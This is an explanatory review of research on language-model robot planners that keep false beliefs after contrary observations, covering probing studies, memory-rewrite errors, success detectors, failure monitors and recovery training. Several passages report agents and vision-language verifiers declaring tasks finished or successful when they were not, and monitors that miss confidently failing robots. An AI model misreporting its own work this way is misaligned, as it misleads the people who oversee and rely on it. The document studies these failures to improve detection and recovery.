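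How often a stopping rule applies matters as much as how disruptive each stop is. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to AI Directory. If one ride in 1,000 included a needless stop, there would be 500 such stops a week. If one in 100,000 included a collision after which the car waited for a remote check, there would be five such waits. Staying put after every collision therefore disrupts few rides, far fewer than stopping at every doubtful reading would. A waiting car should also reassess whether to stay when an ambulance arrives, because staying has become more harmful. An urgent request for a remote check may then be better than waiting or moving blindly.

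A company faces the same choice for its whole fleet when it doesn't know why its cars are making an error. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Either measure would have reduced the risk to students before anyone found the cause, though Waymo would have lost rides or needed extra staff for a few hours a day.

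## Do language-model planners hold on to false beliefs?

A language-model planner is a large language model that chooses a robot's next steps based on instructions and reported observations. Such planners sometimes keep acting on a false belief after reading an observation that contradicts it. The most detailed evidence comes from failures that researchers selected for study, so it is more useful for understanding how this happens than for estimating how often it happens.

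### Where a planner keeps its beliefs

A language-model planner works out its beliefs again at each step from the text it receives. Unlike a Kalman filter, it usually has no separate estimate of the situation or measure of uncertainty.

Developers keep the agent's past in different forms, and some agents combine them.

| Form | What happens when an observation arrives | How a false belief can survive |
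|---|---|---|
| Full text history | The program adds the observation to the text | The model gives the observation too little weight |
| Written memory | The model rewrites a short summary | The model copies the false claim into the new summary |
| Stored entries, such as "mug: cupboard" | The program changes the entries that match | No observation triggers a change to the outdated entry |

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that an agent with a plain text history lacks a sufficient statistic, a summary of everything the past reveals about the present. A Bayes filter's belief is such a summary as long as the filter's model is right. The paper claims that no amount of reasoning over raw text can replace it. This claim may be too strong, because the full text contains all the evidence a filter would use, as well as readings that a validation gate would have discarded, though nothing guarantees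 that the language model will weigh that evidence correctly.

A belief written as text also doesn't show how well supported it is. The sentence "the pot is empty" is the same whether the agent has checked once or ten times, whereas a filter's odds would be very different.

### Asking the model what it believes

Wang and colleagues studied belief inertia in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They collected 100 cases in which an agent received an observation but then reasoned as if it had not, such as when an agent kept looking for a knife it had just observed. Some agents had learned by imitating expert runs, and others had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success.

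They then probed the agent's belief with a yes-or-no question about the neglected fact, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The probe uses the scores for "yes" and "no":

raw score = logit of "yes" − logit of "no", with the history

bias = logit of "yes" − logit of "no", without the history

belief = raw score − bias

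true belief value = belief if the correct answer is "yes", −belief if it is "no"

Suppose a knife is on the table and the model is asked whether one is there. With the history, the model scores "yes" at 4.0 and "no" at 5.5, so the raw score is −1.5. Without the history, it scores them at 3.0 and 3.5, so the bias is −0.5. Subtracting the bias from the raw score gives a belief of −1.0. Since the correct answer is "yes", the true belief value is also −1.0, which means the history has moved the model away from the truth.

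Wang and colleagues asked each question at three points.

| When they asked | True belief value |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Close to zero |
| After the action, before the observation | Strongly negative |
| After the observation | Slightly higher, but still negative |

The agent formed the false belief when it acted, before it had any evidence of the result. The robot in front of the door also became more confident when it pushed, but its next camera reading could still change its belief. In a Bayes filter, a reading that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds by 99. The difference between two words' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, so the same evidence would add about 4.6 to that difference. The agents' logit differences hardly moved, even though the simulator's reports are reliable.

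### How much the probe can show

The probe's answer usually predicts what the agent will write in its next step. In a separate check on 100 cases, Wang and colleagues found that the two agreed 96% of the time when the agent's reasoning implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

That agreement makes the last row of the table less surprising. Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent's next step ignored the observation, so a probe that predicts the next step was bound to find a false belief there. The earlier rows are more informative because they show that the error starts at the action. But the selection favours actions whose results the agent had predicted wrongly, and the 100 cases don't show how often agents make such predictions or recover from them. Wang and colleagues report that ignoring observations was the main kind of failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs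 under every training method they examined.

Subtracting the bias can also change the result. If the model slightly favours "yes" with the history (+0.5) but strongly favours it without (+1.5), the belief score is −1.0. The probe then records a false belief even though the model would still correctly answer "yes". The subtraction may also remove useful general knowledge, such as that knives are usually in kitchens.

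The paper's trained agents use models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and all the tasks are in text.

### Telling the agent the truth

To test whether the false belief caused the mistake, Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the agent's text after the observation. The true belief value became positive, and both kinds of agent succeeded much more often on the same 100 cases.

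The agents could therefore choose a suitable action once they had the right facts. But the correction may not have worked only by changing the one belief. A description of the true state may also contain other useful facts, and it restates the neglected fact in plainer words at the end of the text. A stricter test would repeat only the original observation in one group of cases and add an equally long but irrelevant description in another.

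Long histories, in which an agent could overlook the observation, don't explain most of these failures. When Wang and colleagues cut the history to its two most recent turns, which still included the observation, the agents ignored it in 95% of the cases. Long histories may cause other failures.

The agents' training may be part of the cause. Expert runs consist mostly of actions that work, so a model trained on them may learn to treat an action as done once it has written the command. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Reinforcement learning, in which agents also experience failed actions, did not remove the problem.

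### Errors in a written memory

An agent with a written memory doesn't keep its full history. After each step, the model writes a new summary from the old one:

new memory = model(current subtask, old memory, last action, new observation)

The next step uses only the new summary and the latest observation, so older evidence is lost unless the summary includes it. A false claim can persist because the model copies it from one summary to the next. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-consistency bias and follows two claims through one recorded run.

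At one point in the run, the model's memory listed the agent's location as the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location in its new memory but kept the claim about the pot.

The false claim about the pot lasted through several more updates, although the observations repeatedly showed that the pot was empty. The claim became vague and then disappeared, but the memory never included the fact that the pot was empty. The model corrected the agent's location but then got it wrong again, even though the agent was still in the kitchen.

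The second error is especially unlike a filter's. Once a Bayes filter has seen strong evidence for the kitchen, it needs strong evidence to move its belief back to the bathroom. A written memory can lose a correct claim in a single careless rewrite. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of correcting a false claim and a 5% chance of spoiling a correct one. In the long run, the claim is false a third of the time, however many correct observations arrive. (These rates are invented, since nobody can estimate them from one run.)

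Agreement between successive summaries is also weak evidence that they are right, because each is partly copied from the one before. A summary can lose its errors by leaving things out, so Choi and colleagues recommend measuring how many correct facts a memory keeps as well as how many false ones it drops.

They chose this run after the fact, so it shows that such errors occur but not how common they are. The errors also don't necessarily make a task fail. On ALFWorld, the basic version of their agent, built on a 3-billion-parameter model, completed about 93% of tasks, so persistent memory errors could have caused it to fail at most about 7% of them.

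### When the evidence stays in storage

A household robot may need to remember events from several days earlier, which makes it harder to find the right evidence. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated households in which people talk, move objects and change device settings, sometimes out of the robot's sight. A memory system stores what the robot could observe. For each question, it passes up to five records to a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which writes the answer.

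In one example, Bob sets a weekend coffee routine for 08:30. Two days later, he sets the coffee timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot changes it to 07:00. When asked what Bob's mistaken setting was, an agent using the memory system Mem0 answered 08:30 because it had retrieved the routine but not the mistaken setting.

The table covers 310 questions and 21 planning tasks. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the answers from 0 to 1. The planning score is for written plans. ObsMem is the paper's own system.

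| Memory system | Answer score | Questions with a relevant session found | Needed events found | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.71 | 88% | 54% | 0.68 |
| A-mem | 0.58 | 84% | 36% | 0.54 |
| Mem0 | 0.55 | 82% | 38% | 0.53 |
| GraphMem | 0.46 | 81% | 24% | 0.48 |
| MemoryOS | 0.31 | 45% | 9% | 0.34 |

Most of the systems usually found a relevant part of the history, but even the best one missed nearly half of the events needed for an answer. Belief inertia may therefore not be the cause of many wrong answers. The ALFWorld agents were given the contrary observation, while the model here often never received it.

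*Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), warns that a stored summary written months ago may also override a fresh observation because the search program ranks the summary higher. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

ObsMem reduces these errors partly by keeping old and new states as separate, dated facts. It also gives each fact a status. A fact is "fresh" if the robot observed it directly and nothing has happened since that could have changed it. It becomes "stale" or "uncertain" after events that might have changed it, and "contradicted" when conflicting evidence arrives. A fact the robot only heard from someone starts as "stale".

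In a test on 62 questions, hiding these statuses from the model lowered the answer score from 0.70 to 0.65. On the six questions about changes that the robot had not seen at first, the score fell from 0.28 to zero. Each answer was marked from 0 to 3, so that is a loss of five points out of 18, which is too little data to measure the benefit. The score of only 0.28 with the statuses suggests that they left most of the problem unsolved.

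The simulation gives every object a unique name and records who saw each event. A real robot would have to work these out with its own sensors, and any errors would enter the memory as facts.

### A remembered location and fewer looks

An agent that remembers where things are has less reason to look for them. For *Ego2World*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulated kitchens they built from annotated videos of people cooking. The simulator hides the true state of the kitchen from the agent. The agent keeps its own record of objects and places, which it updates from local observations and reports of whether its actions worked.

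In one experiment, Alibaba's model Qwen-Plus worked through 51 tasks twice, once keeping its record for a whole cooking session and once with the program erasing it before each small group of actions.

| Measure | Record kept | Record erased |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the simulator accepted | 45.9% | 41.8% |
| Requests to look at an area | 95 | 976 |
| Text processed, in millions of tokens | 27.1 | 23.6 |
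| Tasks completed | 6 of 51 | 6 of 51 |

Keeping the record cut the number of looks by 90%. The number of completed tasks did not change, but there were so few successes that the experiment could have missed a difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

Looking less often can leave a false belief uncorrected. Before picking something up, the agent asks for a picture only if the object is neither in view nor in its record with a confidence of at least 0.5. If the agent has recorded the wrong location with that much confidence, it doesn't ask for the picture that could have corrected it, at least until an action fails or it happens to see the object. The robot that turned away from the door after one "closed" reading had the same problem.

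The confidence scores offer little protection against outdated entries. Cheng and colleagues say they are not calibrated probabilities. The program gives an object it has just observed a score of 1.0 and doesn't lower it as time passes, so an entry from an hour ago can look as reliable as one from a second ago.

The agent did better on some tasks with its record kept and on others with it erased. In one task, it had to add squash, a concentrated fruit drink, to a glass. With the record kept, it poured the squash. With the record erased, it failed three times to pick up the squash, then picked up the glass and never poured. In a task that involved preparing mushrooms, the agent finished with the record erased and got stuck with it kept. The logs don't prove that a particular entry in the record caused either result. Cheng and colleagues point out that an experimenter would have to change the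 entry and run the task again to establish that.

Cheng and colleagues were more positive about memory in an earlier version of the paper, from May 2026. They wrote that it improved task completion, but their statistical tests did not establish the improvement. In longer runs, memory cut the number of looks per task from 8.0 to about 3.5 but did not consistently improve the agent's plans. Cheng and colleagues suggest that half-prepared ingredients and similar-looking objects filled the record with confusing or outdated entries. The May version also describes a rule that makes the agent look again when it has not seen an object for a set number of steps. The memory program in the later comparison has no such time limit.

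### Larger models and camera images

Larger models can also keep outdated beliefs. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in simulated multi-room buildings. Each model explored by moving, turning and observing, and regularly wrote out a map of each object's estimated position. The experimenters then moved or turned some objects and let the model explore again.

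The models often kept an object's old position on their maps after directly observing the object in its new position. This problem occurred when the simulator described the view in words, such as "chair is front-left and near", and was considerably worse when the simulator supplied images.

Comparing the two versions helps separate belief inertia from poor perception. Some of the extra errors with images may be perception errors, because a model that misreads an image has not really received the evidence. The paper also finds that perception limited the models' maps from the start. But the models still kept old positions in the text version, which has no image to misread. And their maps got worse over time in ways that perception alone did not explain, much as the written memory in *KEEPER* lost a location after it had been corrected.

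Text assistants have a related problem with facts that change by implication. If a user mentions cycling to work and later mentions a broken leg, the assistant should infer that the cycling has stopped. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such scenarios, with three questions about each. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it. A household robot could make the same mistake if someone asks for "the mug on the table" after the robot has seen that the table is empty.

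These results show that the problem is not limited to very small models, but not how it changes as models improve. *STALE* and *Theory of Space* use different tasks from the ALFWorld study, so their scores can't be compared with the results from its 100 cases. *Ego2World* ran six planners, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same 105 tasks, and each fully completed between four and seven. But a planner can fail such a task for many reasons besides a false belief. Cheng and colleagues had also turned off the models' optional step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped them detect contradictions.

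Larger models may need less help. When Wang and colleagues made each agent compare its observations with what the agent had expected, the average success rate rose by 3.3 percentage points for the large model DeepSeek V3.2 and by 10.4 points for the small models. However, they trained the small models to make the comparison and only instructed the large one to make it, so the training may explain the difference.

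To measure the trend properly, a study would have to give weak and strong models the same histories, including cases where they respond correctly, and count how often each model fails to revise a false belief. It would also have to include the strongest models of late 2026, which are missing from all the studies described here.

### When the observation itself may be wrong

All of these experiments took place in text or simulation, where the reports that contradicted a belief were usually correct. Believing every observation immediately would work well for an agent in ALFWorld, but not for a robot with an imperfect camera.

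Language models can also give up a correct belief too easily. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) gives examples from robots that share reports. In one, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, received weak evidence against a well-supported belief that it should have kept. It switched to the other explanation, giving it a probability of 53%, and cited only the new report.

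In another example, the experimenters removed the times from the reports. An old report arrived late, and the same model treated it as current. It gave the two possible states a probability of 50% each, when it should have used only the newer report. The missing times made the task harder, but a robot's planner will have the same problem if its text history doesn't record when the sensors made each observation.

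A fair test on a physical robot would therefore include false alarms as well as real changes. If an experimenter moves the cup in half of the trials and only hides it briefly from the camera in the other half, a planner that always revises its belief and one that never does will each be right in only half of the trials.

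## What makes a language-model planner correct itself?

A language-model planner is more likely to correct itself if it must compare each observation with the result it expected, or if a separate program checks the result. Both approaches have raised success rates in tests. However, the first helped a strong model only slightly, and the best of 13 visual checkers in a 2026 test misjudged about one robot attempt in four.

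In 2022, the system Inner Monologue already had a language model revise a robot's plan in response to feedback. The newer methods address planners that receive feedback but don't use it.

### Comparing expectation with observation

Wang and colleagues, whose probe found belief inertia in small agents, designed a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). After each action, the agent writes three short texts before choosing the next one:

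- The estimate describes what the agent expected to observe.
- The verification compares the estimate with the actual observation.
- The update is a new belief state, which covers where the agent is, what it is holding and what it knows about the objects it needs.

Suppose an agent tries to take a knife from a drawer, but the drawer is locked. It should write that it expected to be holding the knife, that the observation contradicts this, and that its hand is empty. The belief state then replaces most of the earlier history.

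The paper's text and formula disagree about the first step. According to the text, the agent makes its estimate before it processes the new observation. But the printed formula includes that observation:

estimate = model(old belief, last action, new observation)

The prompts in the appendix follow the formula. The model receives the observation first, then writes a single "Reason" field about what it expected, what it saw and whether the two conflict. The model therefore writes its estimate after the fact and can adjust it to fit the observation.

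One of the paper's measurements also suggests that EVU may work mainly by making the model write about the observation. In the cases chosen for belief inertia, the estimate alone moved the agent's belief towards the truth. If the estimate were a real prediction by an agent with a false expectation, it should have repeated the false belief. But restating the observation before writing a belief helped less than EVU did, so comparing the estimate with the observation seems to add something.

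The table gives success rates on tasks unlike those in training. ReAct is a prompt that makes the model reason before every action, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and VirtualHome simulates household chores.

| Model and method | Benchmark | Without EVU | With EVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | ALFWorld | 42.3% | 47.6% |
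| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct | ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct | VirtualHome | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, imitation | ALFWorld | 20.1% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | ALFWorld | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | ScienceWorld | 13.7% | 45.3% |

The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so DeepSeek's gain with ReAct is only three tasks, which could easily be chance. The GRPO agent's gain is 11 tasks. But EVU raised the success rate in all 54 comparisons in the paper's main results, which is unlikely to be chance alone, even though many of the comparisons use the same tasks.

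EVU and ordinary reasoning provide some of the same benefit. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek did exactly as well with EVU alone as with ReAct alone. Extra reasoning without a comparison did not help. When Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek to reflect several times, it succeeded on 46.3% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with plain ReAct, and used more reasoning text than with EVU.

Better summaries don't explain the whole gain either. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, a trained agent with EVU succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 64.9% for MEM1, which compresses the history but has no comparison step.

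EVU makes each turn's output longer, but it shortens the input. For Qwen2.5-3B, the total text processed per task fell from 1,213 to 893 tokens, and the average number of turns fell from 20.4 to 18.2.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse, noisy or ambiguous observations may make the agent's beliefs unstable. EVU has no equivalent of a sensor's error rate, so the method gives the agent no way to judge when to doubt an observation instead of its belief.

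### Training a written memory

In *KEEPER*, Choi and colleagues used training, instead of an extra step at run time, to try to improve the summary that their agent rewrites after every action. They trained the agent to imitate recorded runs and added up to four further goals to the same stage.

The most successful goal was to predict a label related to reward. During training, a small extra network reads the language model's internal activity after the model has processed the summary, and tries to predict the label. Suppose two histories lead to the same room, but the agent has completed a necessary step in only one. If their labels differ, the network can predict both correctly only if the model's internal activity reflects whether the step was completed. This pushes the model to retain facts that matter for control. The extra network is not used when the agent acts.

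Another goal limited how strongly the old summary affects the next one. The program alters the old summary and calculates:

sensitivity = change in the new internal representation / change in the old summary

Training penalises sensitivity above 1. If each rewrite of the summary halved the effect of an error, only an eighth would remain after three rewrites. But a model that ignored its old summary would also have low sensitivity, and it would forget true facts along with false ones.

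The table shows results on unseen tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters. ScienceWorld scores include credit for partly completed tasks, while ALFWorld figures are success rates.

| Additional training goal | ScienceWorld score | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 92.5% |
| Predict a reward-related label | 49.0 | 95.5% |
| Predict the next situation | 44.5 | 91.8% |
| Match a reference summary | 40.9 | 90.3% |
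| Limit sensitivity to the old summary | 48.6 | 94.8% |
| All four | 47.7 | 91.8% |

Reward prediction also scored highest after a further stage of reinforcement learning, with 50.5 on ScienceWorld against 42.1 for the agent with no additional goal. Before that stage, its lead on ALFWorld was only four tasks out of 134.

These results don't establish that the agent corrected more false beliefs. Choi and colleagues traced errors in only one run, which used the agent without additional goals. The agent also uses the same model parameters to write the summary and choose actions, so the training may have improved its choices without making its memory more accurate.

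### Removing the record of an error

Software that shortens or repairs an agent's history may remove the agent's mistakes, which seems sensible because a model can repeat an error it finds there. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the mistake's effects remain in the world. Their agents used software tools instead of robot arms, so the experimenters could restore exactly the same situation many times.

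In the first experiment, an agent filled in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right value for each square. The experimenters stopped it at 319 points where it had entered a wrong value. They left that value in the plan and had another model continue from one of four versions of the history. They counted how many of the next two or three squares needing work ended up correct.

| History given to the next model | Squares correct |
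|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a true note giving the error and the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last two versions contain the same correct value. Adding it in a note helped, but writing it into the agent's past action did more harm than leaving the history unchanged.

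One explanation is that a model uses the history to determine what work remains. If the history shows a step as correctly completed, the model is unlikely to return to it, and the wrong value stays in the plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because about two thirds of the loss came from squares not mentioned in the edit. Pakhomov and colleagues have not established a mechanism for that part.

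The second experiment stopped agents just after an action that changed a database, then varied whether the change was really there and whether the history reported success. The figures are the share of whole tasks that two models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, went on to complete.

| State of the database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |
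| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

Some models repeated an action after a false report that it had failed. In tasks where the action had added a row to the database, claude-sonnet-5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. A robot with the same problem might pour a second cup of water into a full glass.

The experimenters repeated the test with six more models, bringing the total to eight. In six of the eight, the effect of a success report clearly depended on the true state. The dependence was less clear in a seventh, and the test detected no such dependence in gpt-4o-mini.

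The experiments changed the truth of the record and its wording together, so their effects can't be separated. In the first, the helpful note came from the user and made clear that work remained, while the harmful edit appeared as the agent's own completed action. In the second, the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success message was the program's normal reply.

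A robot's failed actions also have effects. Suppose a robot knocks a mug off a table while trying to grasp it. If software deletes the failed grasp from the history, the planner loses its best reason to look on the floor. A safer edit would keep the record of the failure and add a correction. In a separate test, a note containing only the correct value gave most of the benefit of the full note.

A robot rarely has a verified correction available, and a report that an action ran is a poor substitute. In the runs that Pakhomov and colleagues drew on for their first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of them, the plan contained a wrong value, which the program had set as commanded and then confirmed as set.

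### Judging success from images

A success detector is a program that uses images to check whether a robot has completed its task. Developers often use a vision-language model for this, and the planner can retry if the model reports a failure.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of which used real robots. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector judges correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, and no detector scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact between parts.

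A score of 0.77 could mean, for example, that a detector recognises 94% of successes and 60% of failures. If 20 of 100 attempts fail, it would miss eight failures and trigger about five needless retries. After each missed failure, the planner would continue in the false belief that the attempt had succeeded.

The errors that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected were often false reports of success. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. Gemma-4-31B, the second-best detector, labelled the attempt a success and described the apple as visible inside the bowl. In another, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera view, but two other views showed them on the table. The model again labelled the attempt a success. Its reasoning was longer on average when it was wrong, so longer reasoning alone is unlikely to fix these errors.

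Training models specifically to recognise robot failures didn't help either. All five detectors trained this way scored below the general models they were built from, though two of the differences were tiny. Cropping the images to the area that mattered raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Detecting failure inside a vision-language-action model

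A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movements. A monitor can check the model's internal activity and planned movements for signs of a problem without using another model to interpret the scene.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals to detect when a robot is failing. The first measures how unusual the model's internal activity is compared with its training data. Like a validation gate, it uses a squared difference scaled by the normal variation. The second compares overlapping plans. If a model plans 50 movements, carries out 25 and plans again, the second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one. Large disagreements that persist suggest that the robot is failing. The monitor raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold.

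They tested the monitor with two vision-language-action models on six real-robot tasks, with about 80 attempts each. Their main score is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the failures. It ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, depending on the task and model. Random alarms would score about the same as the share of attempts that failed. The monitor added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, while the competing methods were too slow to use in real time.

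A confident false belief can leave both a robot's internal activity and its plans looking normal. Seligmann and colleagues note that the monitor may therefore miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. *FailureSpot* (2026) also describes failed attempts in which successive plans remained very similar. A robot that repeatedly closes its gripper beside a cup may have consistent plans throughout.

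### Training real robots to recover

Detecting a failure doesn't help if the robot can't do anything about it. Most robot training data consists of successful attempts from normal starting positions, so a model may never have learned what to do with a fallen object.

In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to perform a task and another to repair the scene after a failure. While a two-armed robot works, the vision-language model Gemini 3.8 Flash compares new images with the starting scene every ten seconds. If something has gone wrong, Gemini specifies a repair, such as pushing down a ring that is stuck on a peg. The repair model has up to 50 seconds to carry it out. Gemini then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt and calls a person if it is not.

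The experiment covered four tasks, including packing a pencil box and stacking rings, with 20 trials each. The original task model succeeded in 19 of 80 trials. After further training on successful attempts and human demonstrations collected on the robots, it succeeded in 62. With the repair model also available during the trials, it succeeded in 70. The further training accounted for most of the improvement, and the eight additional successes with the repair model could partly be due to chance.

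Liu and colleagues also found that, during training on one task, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round but in none of seven in the fourth. The monitor typically took about five seconds to answer, so a failure could go unnoticed for around 15 seconds even if the monitor judged it correctly. That delay may be acceptable when a robot is putting a ring on a peg, but not when a vehicle is moving.

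The robot can also learn to recover without a separate monitor. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) first cut each recorded recovery at the point where the correction begins. They train the model on the correction as a new episode, so it learns to respond to the displaced object in front of it rather than to the mistake that displaced it. They then train it on the complete recordings, with low values attached to the mistakes and high values to the corrections. When the robot acts, the program always prompts the model for high-value behaviour.

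On simulated and real tasks with deliberately introduced errors, the average success rate rose from 20% to 75%. This does not conflict with the finding that cleaning an agent's history can hurt. Liufu and colleagues remove the past mistake from the first stage of training but leave its effects visible in the camera images. Their model chooses each action from the current observation alone, so it cannot retain an outdated written claim, or anything else the camera no longer shows, such as whether a closed box is empty.

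Recovery skills may not cover new kinds of failure. *ReCoVLA* (2026) describes a Fetch robot that starts a repair only if its detector recognises a type of failure from training in simulation. Otherwise, the original model continues. Recova's call for human help is safer in such cases, if the monitor notices the failure.

### When the verifier shares the planner's error

A developer may use the same language model to plan an action and to judge its result. The model's judgment is weak evidence if it misreads the scene in the same way both times. Navasardyan and colleagues measured how often two models misjudged the same attempts, although they tested detectors rather than pairs of planners and verifiers.

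The overlap between two models' errors is the number of attempts both misjudged divided by the number at least one misjudged. It averaged 0.28 across all pairs of models. Less accurate models overlap more by chance, so the table converts the figures for one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, into approximate error rates. That model misjudged about 35% of attempts overall.

| Other model | Reported overlap | How often Qwen3-VL-4B was wrong when the other model was wrong |
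|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, from the same family | 0.40 | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 50% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.22 | 44% |

The model from the same family shared the most errors, but the unrelated models also shared more than expected by chance. Using a different model as the verifier should therefore help, though less than it would if the models' errors were independent. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, but only 0.55 on contact-rich assembly.

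A verifier's tendency to answer "success" makes the errors it shares with the planner more harmful. A planner with belief inertia treats its action as successful, and a verifier that resolves unclear images in favour of success will confirm the mistake. Giving the verifier the planner's reasoning could strengthen this tendency. Pakhomov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models caught an error less often when it was presented as their own than as the user's. Those studies used older models, but they suggest that a verifier should receive the instruction and the images without the planner's account.

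A verifier with different evidence should help more than a second opinion on the same images. If a gripper closes completely, there is probably nothing between its fingers, even if the camera appears to show an object there. A simple program can compare the measured gap with the width of the object, much as a state estimator checks a measurement against its prediction. Four of the sources in *FailBench* had recorded forces or sound, but the detectors received only images and the instruction, so the test doesn't show how much touch or sound would have improved their judgements.

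## Does a language model above the controller make recovery more or less likely?

In the few published direct comparisons, robots completed more tasks with a language-model planner above the controller than without one. Most of these comparisons were run in simulation, and none checked whether the planner would correct a false belief deliberately introduced into the controller. Whether a planner helps probably depends on which evidence reaches it and how soon it has to answer.

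### Three layers and what passes between them

In a layered design, a planner sets goals and a middle layer turns each goal into motion. A state estimator supplies both with positions, speeds and similar quantities. The middle layer may be a conventional motion planner or a learned policy, a trained network that chooses movements. The estimator might update 100 times a second, the middle layer 10 times a second, and the planner once every few seconds.

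Google DeepMind's robot system, as described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), has two models. The planner, a vision-language model, receives the user's request and feedback from the scene, and splits the task into steps. It sends each step to a vision-language-action model as an ordinary sentence, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model uses camera images to turn the sentence into movements. The planner judges when the step is finished and sends the next one.

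*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner's successor processes continuous video and can work out the next step while the robot is still moving. Other robot planners send the controller a path drawn on the camera image instead of a sentence. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) notes that such systems mostly lack explicit reasoning about whether a step could fail.

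NVIDIA's driving system joins the layers more closely. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a single model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then generates a path for about the next six seconds. In the paper's simulations, a conventional controller follows that path.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the released code, that the path generator reads the model's stored internal activity, which covers the images and the car's motion as well as the text. The generator can therefore still use a detail that the written explanation left out.

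The released model also receives only the four latest sets of images, taken ten times a second, so a pedestrian who has been hidden for half a second no longer appears in them. But its input doesn't include its earlier explanations, so it cannot copy a false statement from one decision to the next.

### Why recovery might improve

A language model can use common knowledge to recognise that a situation makes no sense. Schiaparelli's software had no rule against a negative altitude, but a language model that received the altitude in words could recognise that a lander on a parachute cannot be below the ground. Both spacecraft would have had time to query a model, because Schiaparelli dropped its parachute 30 seconds after its radar began to return correct ranges, and Hitomi's software rejected its star tracker for hours. Nobody has tested a language model in either situation.

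A language-model planner can also propose explanations that no engineer listed in advance, such as that a mug's handle has broken off or that a child has taken the mug to the garden. The diagnosis programs for delivery robots could choose only among faults that someone had modelled. Liu and colleagues describe a system called Recova, in which the agent can select a known correction or develop a new one, and keeps the solutions that work.

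The planner can then ask for more evidence, from another camera angle or from a person. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks for human help when uncertain.

The controller below the language model often has no check of its own. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, found that most vision-language-action systems cannot detect failures. It describes one layered system, LoHoVLA, that generates the movement again after a first failure and replaces the whole step if the same failure recurs. LoHoVLA thus treats repeated failure as evidence that the plan, and not just the movement, is wrong.

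Recovery does not always require a separate planner. In one run recorded in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left. The action model, which can write out its own reasoning, immediately switched to picking up the bottle with the left hand.

### Why recovery might get worse

A planner may receive only a summary, such as "holding cup: yes" or "altitude: 0 m". If a validation gate has already discarded the contrary readings, the planner cannot use them. Camera images give the planner some independent evidence, but they don't show everything that force sensors, rangefinders and gyroscopes measure.

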